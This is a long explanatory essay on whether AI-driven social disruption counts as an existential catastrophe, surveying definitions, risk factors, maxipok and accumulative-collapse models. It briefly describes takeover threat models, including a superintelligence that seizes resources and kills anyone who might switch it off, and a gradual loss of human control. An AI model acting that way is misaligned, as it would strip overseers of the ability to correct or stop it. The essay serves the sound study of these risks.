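# Social disruption from technology: judging whether it is an existential threat or a serious problem, and what institutional adaptation changes

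## The question and the terms it needs

Social disruption from technology is large, fast change in work, power, trust or security as a technology spreads. The Industrial Revolution, a familiar example, drew people into fast-growing cities, put many of them to work under harsh conditions and widened inequality. Socialism and Marxism arose partly in response. Most recent writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and opinions differ on how bad the disruption could get. Some people see a grave problem from which societies can recover, as they did from the early factory system, while others think it could ruin humanity's whole future.

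The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the first view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists harms to expect from AI even if it spreads much as electricity and the internet did: mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentrated power, eroded trust, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, and mass surveillance. They judge that such risks "are unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious".

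The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh starts from a similar list but reaches a different conclusion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of recent scenarios of slow-moving AI catastrophe, describes her 2025 account as one in which comparatively mild harms accumulate and converge until society collapses irreversibly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also reach an existential verdict, but they fear that people will gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. If that loss went far enough, they write, it "would be an existential catastrophe". The conference version of their paper is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

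Taken literally, these verdicts barely contradict each other, since an outcome can be both possible and unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial", which is hard to reconcile with "unlikely". Neither side quantifies its verdict, and Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the scope of theirs. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, leave out military AI, and decline to say what follows the world they sketch. Deciding between the two views therefore requires working out what would have to happen for the harms to become existential, and that takes some agreed terms.

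### Five terms

A *global catastrophe* is serious damage to human well-being across the world, from which recovery may be possible. The standard example is the Black Death of the fourteenth century, after which the societies it struck rebuilt. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review prepared for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) name it as one of the few events in history that passed a widely used threshold, the death of a tenth of the world's population. By their figures, the influenza of 1918 fell short, killing 5.4% on the highest estimate.

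An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be one. So would a worldwide collapse from which the survivors never recovered, because the definition depends on permanence, not the number of deaths. The U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to extinction, so an American official and a philosopher can use the same phrase for different outcomes.

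Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, describes social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium in a society's norms, institutions or practices. An influential technology need not be disruptive in this sense. Cities could hardly do without wastewater treatment, for example, but it supports the existing order and upsets very little. Disruption also need not last. Hopster contrasts it with transformation, which people cannot easily undo, whereas in a disruption the new form has not yet settled. Of his seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is, the depth of its effects is a core one and reversibility is arguably subsidiary. Whether a technology is an existential threat, however, depends almost entirely on reversibility. A very high ranking for disruptiveness could therefore leave open whether the technology is an existential threat.

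Disruption is not always bad on balance. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) discuss birth control alongside deepfakes and cultured meat. They argue that socially disruptive technologies burden people by weakening their ability to find their moral bearings and coordinate with one another, but may still contribute to moral progress.

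An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, organisations or norms by which a society coordinates. Courts, markets, elections and treaties are all institutions. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, for example, has prohibited the development, production, stockpiling and use of biological weapons since 1975.

*Institutional adaptation* means changes in institutions that reduce the harm a new technology does or keep its benefits shared. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. New trading curbs followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Adaptation was slower in road safety. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns,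 not only because pedestrians became more careful.

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that reduce harm without changing the technology or how widely it spreads. Institutional adaptation also includes laws that limit what developers may build, but it excludes private precautions such as a pedestrian's caution. Bernardi and colleagues also separate reactive adaptation, which answers harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. The circuit breakers were reactive, which was good enough because the market survived and could be repaired, but a reactive response to an existential catastrophe comes too late by definition.

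### Three claims that need separate answers

Discussions of AI and society often run three claims together:

1. The disruption will be large.
2. The disruption could be existential.
3. Where things go badly wrong, the decisive failure will lie in institutions more than in the technology.

None of these implies either of the others, and the literature contains people who accept one and reject another.

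Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause a large disruption but doubt that it will be existential. Readers sometimes take "normal" in their title to mean "minor", a misreading they corrected in a follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and place their expectations for its effect on labour toward the aggressive end of economists' predictions. Jedlička thinks the spread of AI may bring major social conflict, some of it set off by the mere anticipation of very powerful systems, but he considers the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues unlikely to unfold as written.

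Kulveit and colleagues describe a case of the reverse combination, an existential catastrophe with no visible disruption on the way. The economy grows quickly and people keep their purchasing power, perhaps through public payments or shares in companies, while their part in economic decisions shrinks toward nothing. An observer watching for upheaval would see a boom. The change is enormous by the end, but it need not be fast or disrupt anyone's daily life. If this case is even coherent, calm and prosperity are weak evidence of safety, and the size of the disruption is a poor guide to whether the existential claim is true.

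*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) makes the boldest version of the institutional claim. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper attributes existential risk to the limits of human governance and coordination, which AGI would quickly expose. On this account, grounds for optimism depend "less on AGI itself than on humanity's capacity for institutional and civilizational adaptation".

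One can accept much of that diagnosis without accepting that the threat is existential. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe AI as amplifying society's existing instabilities, and they trace the systemic harms to people and organisations pursuing their own interests. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026) makes a related point about justice. Disruptive technologies force groups to adapt, and because the means of adapting are unevenly distributed, the harms are too. This is a serious criticism of existing social arrangements, even if humanity's survival is never in doubt.

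One can also fear an existential outcome and believe that the decisive failure would be technical. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also disputes that people can keep such systems safe through outside controls without solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Someone persuaded by this could believe that even a country with excellent courts and regulators would lose everything if alignment stayed unsolved. One could reply that letting anyone deploy an unaligned system would itself be an institutional failure.

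That reply shows how easily the institutional claim can become empty. Hopster holds that disruption is never intrinsic to a technology and always depends on how the technology interacts with a particular society. If he is right, institutions contribute to every disruption, and saying that they matter does not help us judge any particular one. A stronger claim, which is worth testing because it could be false, is that institutions people could realistically have built would have prevented the catastrophe even with the same technology spreading at the same pace.

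Readers may also take the institutional claim as reassurance or as a warning, depending on how much they trust institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that the historical record is a substantial reason for caution about predictions of doom, since aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators for managing their hazards. It adds that this record shows only that improvement is possible, not that the safeguards will be adequate in a particular deployment. This seems right, and the same caution applies to the pessimists. Regulators were slow to respond to social media, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, but that does not show that a slow response to another technology will be fatal.

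### Why the classification matters

People will spend more, and accept tighter restrictions, to prevent an irreversible loss. The usual calculation multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of an outcome with value U counts as 0.1 × U. The loss from a recoverable catastrophe is the damage and the years of rebuilding, while the loss from an existential catastrophe is everything that later generations would have had. Even a very small probability of an existential catastrophe can therefore outweigh a recoverable harm that is certain to happen. This can make a policy seem reasonable for preventing the end of civilisation even if it would be absurd as a response to unemployment.

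The restrictions also have drawbacks, so a wrong classification does damage in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. Such policies might help to contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but they would also concentrate the market, and concentration of power is one of the listed systemic risks. Encouraging open-source AI spreads power more widely, but it could be disastrous if the fears about uncontrollable systems are correct. A compromise wouldn't obviously help, because each policy worsens the problem the other is meant to address.

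The label can also have legal effects. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years after the first. The statute's examples of catastrophic and existential threats include those from emerging technologies, but the threshold is systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to human civilisation. The loss of one occupation to automation, however painful, would not ordinarily meet it.

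A problem judged grave but recoverable is still a reason to act. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and democratic backsliding deserve far more attention than catastrophic scenarios. In the follow-up guide, they add that resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody prevented, matters for these diffuse harms too. They say their original essay should have made this clearer.

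The first step is to distinguish an existential catastrophe from other catastrophes. The next is to examine how social disruption could become existential, through collapse or a quiet loss of influence, and whether the damage would be permanent. Estimating a probability or choosing a response makes sense only after comparing the speed of change with the speed of institutions, and judging how much of the problem is due to institutions and how much to technology.

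## Setting the line between a catastrophe and an existential one

Suppose that humanity has a million years ahead of it and that each of those years would be as good as any other. Now consider three events:

- Event A kills half of humanity. The survivors rebuild, and after 500 years they have repaired all the damage.
- Event B kills nobody, but it makes every later year half as good as it would have been, permanently.
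- Event C also kills nobody. It raises the chance that humanity will soon go extinct by five percentage points.

Measured against the whole million years, A is the least serious of the three, though someone living through these events would probably call it by far the worst. The 500 years of rebuilding are 0.05% of the span, so A reduces the value of the future by at most 0.05%, even if those years are worth nothing. B reduces it by 50%. C reduces it by 5% on average, because it adds a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything (assuming that humanity would otherwise have survived).

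The social harms people fear from new technology often look more like B or C than A. A police state that no later generation could remove would resemble B, and a loss of trust that made nuclear war harder to avoid would resemble C. The main definitions of existential catastrophe agree about A, but B and C are harder to classify.

### Bostrom's grid and its thresholds

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced the term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a risk reaches) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be endurable (people recover or cope) or terminal (they die or suffer irreversible damage that ruins their prospects). A life sentence is terminal for one person, a genocide for one people, and an existential risk for humanity. A world war fought with conventional weapons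 or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable, since humanity could recover from either. Bostrom adds that an endurable risk can still be unacceptable.

Ageing is hard to place on this grid. It affects everyone and is fatal, so it looks global and terminal, yet humanity continues because people have children. *A New Typology of Risks*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), links Bostrom's later revision of the grid to this difference between the death of individuals and the end of their lineage.

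*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revises the grid by adding two levels of scope above "global". Trans-generational risks affect many generations, and pan-generational risks affect all or almost all of them. Severity now runs from imperceptible (losing one hair) through endurable (a stolen car) to crushing (a fatal car crash). An existential risk has to be both crushing and pan-generational. Event A is crushing, but 500 years is only about twenty generations, so A is trans-generational and therefore not existential.

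The grid does not set the number of deaths at which a catastrophe becomes global. Sundaram and Mani's review uses a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million deaths, and Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) use a billion. The two thresholds are close, and event A easily exceeds both. But neither threshold marks the point at which a global catastrophe becomes existential.

In the 2013 paper, a risk is existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or could bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop well. Bostrom then lists four ways in which this could happen:

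1. Human extinction.
2. Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could achieve.
3. Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal form that nobody can put right.
4. Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity in good shape and loses its prospects later.

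Event B is hard to place on this list. It leaves people with half the value they could have had, which is too much for a flawed realisation, since that leaves only a small part. But if B halved the future's value by stopping technological progress forever, it would be permanent stagnation and would count as existential. Whether B is existential therefore depends on how the loss happens as well as on its size.

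Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses a shorter definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to *What is existential security*, a forum post about Ord's ideas, this could mean extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Halving something does not ordinarily count as destroying it, so B would probably fall outside Ord's definition. C is an increase in existential risk, but not a catastrophe under either philosopher's definition, because nothing has been lost yet.

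### What it means to lose the future

These definitions depend heavily on what "drastic" and "potential" mean. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines possible meanings of both terms.

One option is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that in fact brings about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On this definition, C is an existential catastrophe only if humanity dies out because of it, so nobody could classify it at the time. Similarly, a worldwide dictatorship might look permanent and then fall. The definition also has odd results. If helping a stranger across the road changed who was later born, and this led a century later to a permanent tyranny, the kind act would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this, since it implies nothing about how anyone should have acted, but she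 prefers to ask what one could expect beforehand.

An existential catastrophe could be defined by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, then added up). "Potential" might mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this meaning on a global dictatorship that has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. The 1% chance of escape keeps the best future possible, so this meaning implies, seemingly wrongly, that humanity's potential has not fallen at all.

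"Potential" might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too, because many of the feared scenarios involve humanity acting badly. Her objection is especially important for social disruption, because if the definition assumes that people respond in the best possible way, a failure to adapt institutions can never count as ruining the future. She concludes that any sensible notion of potential amounts to expected value, and that the term "expected value" is less confusing.

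Expected value depends on probabilities, so we have to choose which ones to use. If we use an observer's own beliefs, a bad mood that made the observer gloomy about the future could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are those the available evidence supports. But even these can place the catastrophe at the wrong time. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and its subjects later find out. The discovery makes the future look far worse, but the damage was done when the dictators took over.

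Her solution is to ask what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Ord draws a similar distinction in a later discussion of climate change. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than feared only showed that the risk had been lower all along. By the same reasoning, an alarming new forecast about AI is not itself a disaster, however much it changes people's expectations.

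Another option is to draw the line using objective chances. A dictatorship might have a high chance of being permanent whether or not anyone has evidence of it. But chances differ between the levels of physics, psychology and politics, so we would have to choose one. Greaves finds this complication unhelpful, though she thinks others could reasonably accept it.

Leaving out some technical detail, her test can be written as follows, where V is the value of the future:

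expected V without the event − expected V with the event > α × (expected V without the event − expected V if humanity died out now)

The fraction α sets how large a loss must be to count as existential. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She also requires the loss to be permanent. Without this condition, a short burst of suffering on an astronomical scale could count, even if life afterwards went back to normal. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

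Here is how the definitions classify the three events:

| Definition | Event A | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Global but endurable | Existential if half is "drastic" | Not a catastrophe, but raises existential risk |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Trans-generational, so not existential | Existential if it is permanent stagnation; otherwise doubtful | Not a catastrophe, but raises existential risk |
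| Ord, 2020 | Not existential | Probably not, since half the potential remains | Not a catastrophe, but raises existential risk |
| Greaves, judged by outcome | Not existential | On the line if α is 50%; not existential if α is 90% | Existential only if extinction follows from it |
| Greaves, judged by expected value | Not existential (at most 0.05%) | On the line if α is 50%; not existential if α is 90% | Not existential (5%) |

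B is a borderline case even with the lower value of α, because the test requires a loss greater than α and a loss of exactly half would fall just short. This is partly an accident of the number chosen for the example, but it also shows that people can agree on every fact about a permanent loss and still disagree about whether it is existential.

C shows a limitation of judging events one at a time. A single C falls far short of either threshold, but eleven of them, each adding five percentage points to the chance of extinction, would together mean an expected loss of 55% of the future. If α is 50%, the series would be an existential catastrophe.

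### Existential risk factors

Ord calls conditions like C existential risk factors. They make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. He took the idea from research on global health. Researchers can sort ill health by disease, such as cancer or heart disease, or ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease itself, but it contributes to several.

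Ord's test works the same way. He estimates how much lower the total existential risk over some period would be if the factor were absent. His main example is war between great powers. He thinks removing it might eliminate as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk, which could make such wars a larger contributor than all natural risks combined.

The subtraction is simple, but estimating the numbers is hard. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* attempts it by tracing specific causal pathways from tension between great powers to existential catastrophe. Contributions can also overlap. If a catastrophe requires both an engineered virus and a failed health system, removing either one prevents it, so each accounts for all of the risk and their contributions add up to 200%. Ord's test measures how much we would gain by removing a factor, so its results can't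 be read as shares of the blame.

Much social disruption may belong in this category. Mass unemployment in some occupations might help bring an aggressive government to power, or leave a country too divided to respond to a pandemic, even though it would not kill a tenth of humanity or by itself end humanity's prospects. Most of the harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list could work this way.

Nearly every misfortune leaves a society slightly less able to cope with the next one, so calling a disruption a risk factor is informative only if we can say which catastrophe it makes more likely, by what route and roughly by how much. A disruption could also lower existential risk overall if it prompted better institutions. The hardships of early industrialisation, for example, led to political movements that sought to reform it.

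### Why the last one per cent is thought to matter

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion, so the survivors of the first war could still have almost all of human history ahead of them, and the second war would destroy that future. His conclusion depends on whether the survivors would eventually rebuild, which is a question of fact.

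Bostrom quantifies the comparison. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives. He gets much larger numbers by including space settlement and minds that run on computers, but the argument holds without them.

On this reasoning, delay hardly matters. *Existential risk*, an Alignment Forum entry, quotes Bostrom's claim that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Similarly, the loss from C is at least a hundred times the loss from A, although A is certain to kill billions of people and C may never hurt anyone.

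Bostrom draws from this a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He describes it as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, since there are clearly other moral goals. It differs from choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so a person who considered only the worst case would plan as if extinction were certain. Even as a rule of thumb, maxipok gives preventing existential catastrophe priority over almost everything else.

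### Whose values draw the line?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in Democratising Risk (2021), object that the field's dominant approach builds a contested moral outlook into its concepts. They say this outlook combines transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits), total utilitarianism and a strong form of concern for the far future.

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. This would include a peaceful and happy society that lasts on Earth for a billion years but chooses never to settle space or alter human biology, because it never reaches technological maturity. Many people would call that society a success. Bostrom even says that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

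In a related complaint, *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's criteria for what counts as existential are selective, and criticises the field for largely ignoring the extensive research on genocide. A genocide that destroys an entire people is terminal for them, and is classed that way in the 2002 grid, but a rule based only on humanity as a whole gives it no special priority.

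Bostrom concedes that what counts as an existential risk depends partly on value judgements, but he replies that not all value judgements are controversial. Almost everyone would agree that a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technology left unused, had lost most of what it could have had. He also argues that uncertainty about values is a reason to avoid existential catastrophe, because if we do not know what the best future looks like, we should preserve our ability to find out and to change course.

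It seems better to keep the concept of existential catastrophe broad, and to say which values a classification relies on, than to define it as extinction. Greaves points out that the extinction definition is the obvious way to avoid value judgements. But it leaves out permanent tyranny, which even people who do not think extinction is very bad are likely to want to include. Stating the values matters because if an outcome is existential only for someone who wants humanity to settle the galaxy, other people have little reason to treat it as an emergency.

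### How much future is there to lose?

Parfit's comparison also depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist. On some "person-affecting" views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and never existing is not bad for anybody. If only deaths among the eight billion people now alive counted, a war that kills 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. Most people would then be right in their first reaction, that the difference between peace and the 99% war is the greater one.

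Discounting the future has a similar effect. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the first 500 years contain more than 99% of the value of all million years. Event A could then be worse than event B, depending on how bad the years of rebuilding were.

Bostrom replies that we have other reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would also frustrate many people's strong preferences, and we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These are good reasons to want humanity to survive, but they do not show that survival should outweigh almost everything else. Bostrom accepts that how much priority it deserves may vary substantially between moral theories.

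The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem, which applies even if future people count fully. In the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, he discusses two mistakes in such calculations: confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods, and ignoring background risk. Surviving this century does not secure a billion years, because humanity also has to survive every later century.

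In a simple model, eliminating extinction risk for one century is no more valuable when the risk is high than when it is low. Suppose the risk is 1% every century, forever, and each century humanity survives is worth the same amount. The expected future is then only 99 centuries long, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to 100. If the risk were 20% per century, the expected future would be four centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise it to five, the same gain of one century.

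This also changes the comparison between A and C. With a constant 1% risk per century, five centuries of rebuilding with no value would reduce the expected value of the future by about 4.9%, and an extra five percentage points of extinction risk this century would reduce it by about 5.1%. The hundredfold gap between the two has almost disappeared, though B still halves the expected value.

The usual reply is that risk will not stay constant. Ord thinks we are living through an unusually dangerous time and could reach what he calls existential security, where risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that even a very small risk makes catastrophe practically certain if it persists for long enough, so the risk has to keep falling or be extremely low. Thorstad, however, sees no empirical basis for expecting risk to fall close to zero after the present period, according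 to *More Everything Forever*, a forum post about a book that draws on his work.

But existential security can matter a great deal even if we aren't confident of achieving it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will be safe for the rest of the million years. The expected future is then more than 1,000 centuries long, and event C is once again much worse than event A. The priority of existential risk therefore depends heavily on the probability of lasting safety, which we have no track record to help us estimate.

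### Losses that fall between the two

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise Maxipok. They accept that the far future is enormously important but question why only drastic losses should count. They imagine that terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government despite this loss.

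To see why this is a mistake, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of a future without catastrophe) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in the value of such a future)

If a future without catastrophe is worth 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second is 1 × −5, a loss of 5. The world government leaves humanity worse off by 4, but only the first part counts under maxipok.

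Ignoring the second part would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It might hold if any reasonably good society eventually became the best one, but an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. It might also hold if value had a low upper limit, so that most surviving societies came close to it. But there seems to be no limit to how bad things could get, so very bad futures could still differ greatly.

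The argument they find hardest to assess is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. Even if that is true, groups with different values might divide the resources, and the future could end up with any fraction of its possible value.

Another defense of maxipok is that lesser changes fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi respond that AI or the settlement of space might make some laws, values or divisions of power effectively permanent, and they think this is at least as likely this century as extinction.

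One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the argument, points out that maxipok is a heuristic, so a few wrong answers do not refute it. The commenter also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy: most permanent changes that take us away from the best futures leave less than 10% of those futures' value, and so are already existential catastrophes. If so, cases like event B or the world government would be rare. The commenter offers this as an intuition, though, and it would be hard to test.

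Another commenter says that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a good reason to build treaties around avoiding extinction, but it doesn't show that lesser permanent losses are unimportant.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the exclusive focus on existential risk with a wider category, "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the original example, events B and C meet that threshold and event A does not. The category also includes permanent harms that fall far short of an existential catastrophe on any of the definitions above. For example, if a technology entrenched a form of inequality that made every later year 5% worse, the loss would be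 as large as that from event C and at least a hundred times as large as that from event A.

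## Tracing how interacting harms could end in collapse

To explain how social disruption could cause an existential catastrophe, we need a causal path, a chain of events leading from the technology to the permanent loss. Writing out each step makes disagreements easier to settle, because anyone who doubts the conclusion can point to the step they don't expect to happen.

### What turns a shock into a disaster

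A strong earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster. It becomes one when people live in the earthquake zone and their buildings cannot withstand the shaking. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow this example from disaster studies to divide existential risk into three components:

- *Hazard* is the external source of harm, such as the earthquake.
- *Vulnerability* is a weakness in the society that the hazard strikes, such as badly built houses.
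- *Exposure* is the contact between the two, such as a city's position in an earthquake zone.

They combine the three in a formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Under this formula, a hazard one-tenth as strong is as dangerous to a society ten times as vulnerable, and the risk is zero if any component is zero. Nobody has a unit for measuring vulnerability to the end of civilisation, so the formula is more useful as a reminder of what to look for than for calculating risk.

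Liu and colleagues think researchers concentrate too much on hazards. That focus makes sense for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable, because good institutions would not help. But historical studies of collapse suggest that even a small shock can bring down a society that is already fragile. A weakness cannot set off a collapse without some shock, though the shock may be too minor for anyone to notice.

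Societies can become vulnerable by failing to act, for instance by not developing food sources that would survive a volcanic winter. They can also become vulnerable by acting carelessly, as when much of the world comes to depend on a few staple crops. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which strengthens deterrence but makes accidental war more likely.

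AI could increase all three components. A program that writes malware adds a hazard, running many hospitals and power grids on the same AI system adds exposure, and propaganda that destroys trust in the authorities adds vulnerability. Liu and colleagues suggest that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda could together make the public so distrustful and international cooperation so difficult that humanity would also handle climate change and engineered diseases less well.

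The formula leaves out the possibility that a hazard can itself make a society more vulnerable. For example, an earthquake that destroys fire stations leaves a city less able to fight the fires that follow.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Effects of this kind are central to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which Jedlička criticises. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

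The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The usual illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over the world's resources to make them and kills anyone who might switch it off.

Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

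Other writers use the second term more loosely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to harms that develop as people use AI repeatedly, and presents these as a separate type of risk that deserves as much attention as existential risk. Kasirzadeh treats accumulation as a route to existential catastrophe. Evidence that the harms of social media have built up over the years would therefore support the paper's claim, but would be only a first step towards supporting Kasirzadeh's.

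Kasirzadeh compares the hypotheses using systems analysis, which treats the world as a network of connected parts and traces how a disturbance spreads from one part to others. The failure of one power station, for example, can cascade through an electrical grid. A disturbance may grow as it spreads, either because one part's failure overloads the next or because the effects loop back to where they began. If it grows enough, it may cross a threshold beyond which the whole system behaves differently.

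She concentrates on the economic, political and military parts of the global system. One loop in the political part begins when a government increases surveillance. Citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

The decisive path starts with a single superintelligence that can reach almost every part of the network, and nothing in the network counterbalances it. The accumulative path starts with many ordinary AI systems. Each one damages only some parts of the network, but the damage combines, and the network gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

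Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Corporations have resisted the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income. The richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens.

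Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail too. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

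The scenario shows how the harms could combine, but it is a weak test of the hypothesis. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a grave emergency even for a healthy, trusting and equal society. To judge how much the earlier harms contributed, we would need to compare the attack's effects on two societies, one weakened by years of AI-related harm and one not. A better illustration would use a trigger that the stronger society could easily survive.

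### Bales's polycrisis model

The philosopher Adam Bales divides a similar account into claims that we can assess separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "polycrisis" for a set of crises that interact. He makes three starting assumptions without arguing for them:

- Power remains divided among many people and institutions, so no single actor can ignore the united opposition of everyone else.
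- Change is fast, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- Nobody builds AI agents with limitless ambitions, like the paperclip maximiser.

AI still becomes far more capable and spreads through the economy, research and the military. The assumptions are useful because they exclude the standard decisive scenarios, so any remaining danger must have a different source.

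**AI will cause many harms.** Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some are easy to imagine at a larger scale. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The claim holds if enough of these harms occur, even if some do not. Bales finished the paper in February 2025 and warns that this part will soon be out of date.

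**The harms will interact, and the result will be much worse than their sum.** If cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of damage and disinformation another 10, this claim requires the two together to do much more than 20. Particular pairs of harms might interact this way. For example, hackers could steal the designs of AI-developed weapons, and people who feel alienated by inequality could be easier to deceive. But Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to all the others. He describes four ways this could happen.

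The social contract could break if inequality rises. More people then try to join the elite, partly to escape relative poverty and partly to gain power. Many fail, and some of those try to overthrow the existing elite with the support of an angry public. Bales takes this broad pattern from the work of Turchin and of Acemoglu and Johnson. The resulting conflict can cause years of instability and leave the state less able to do anything else.

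Society could also exhaust its capacity to respond. Every cyberattack or engineered disease takes up money, expertise and attention. During the worst periods of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little room for anything else. Repeated disasters can also tire people out, so that they stop using the resources they still have.

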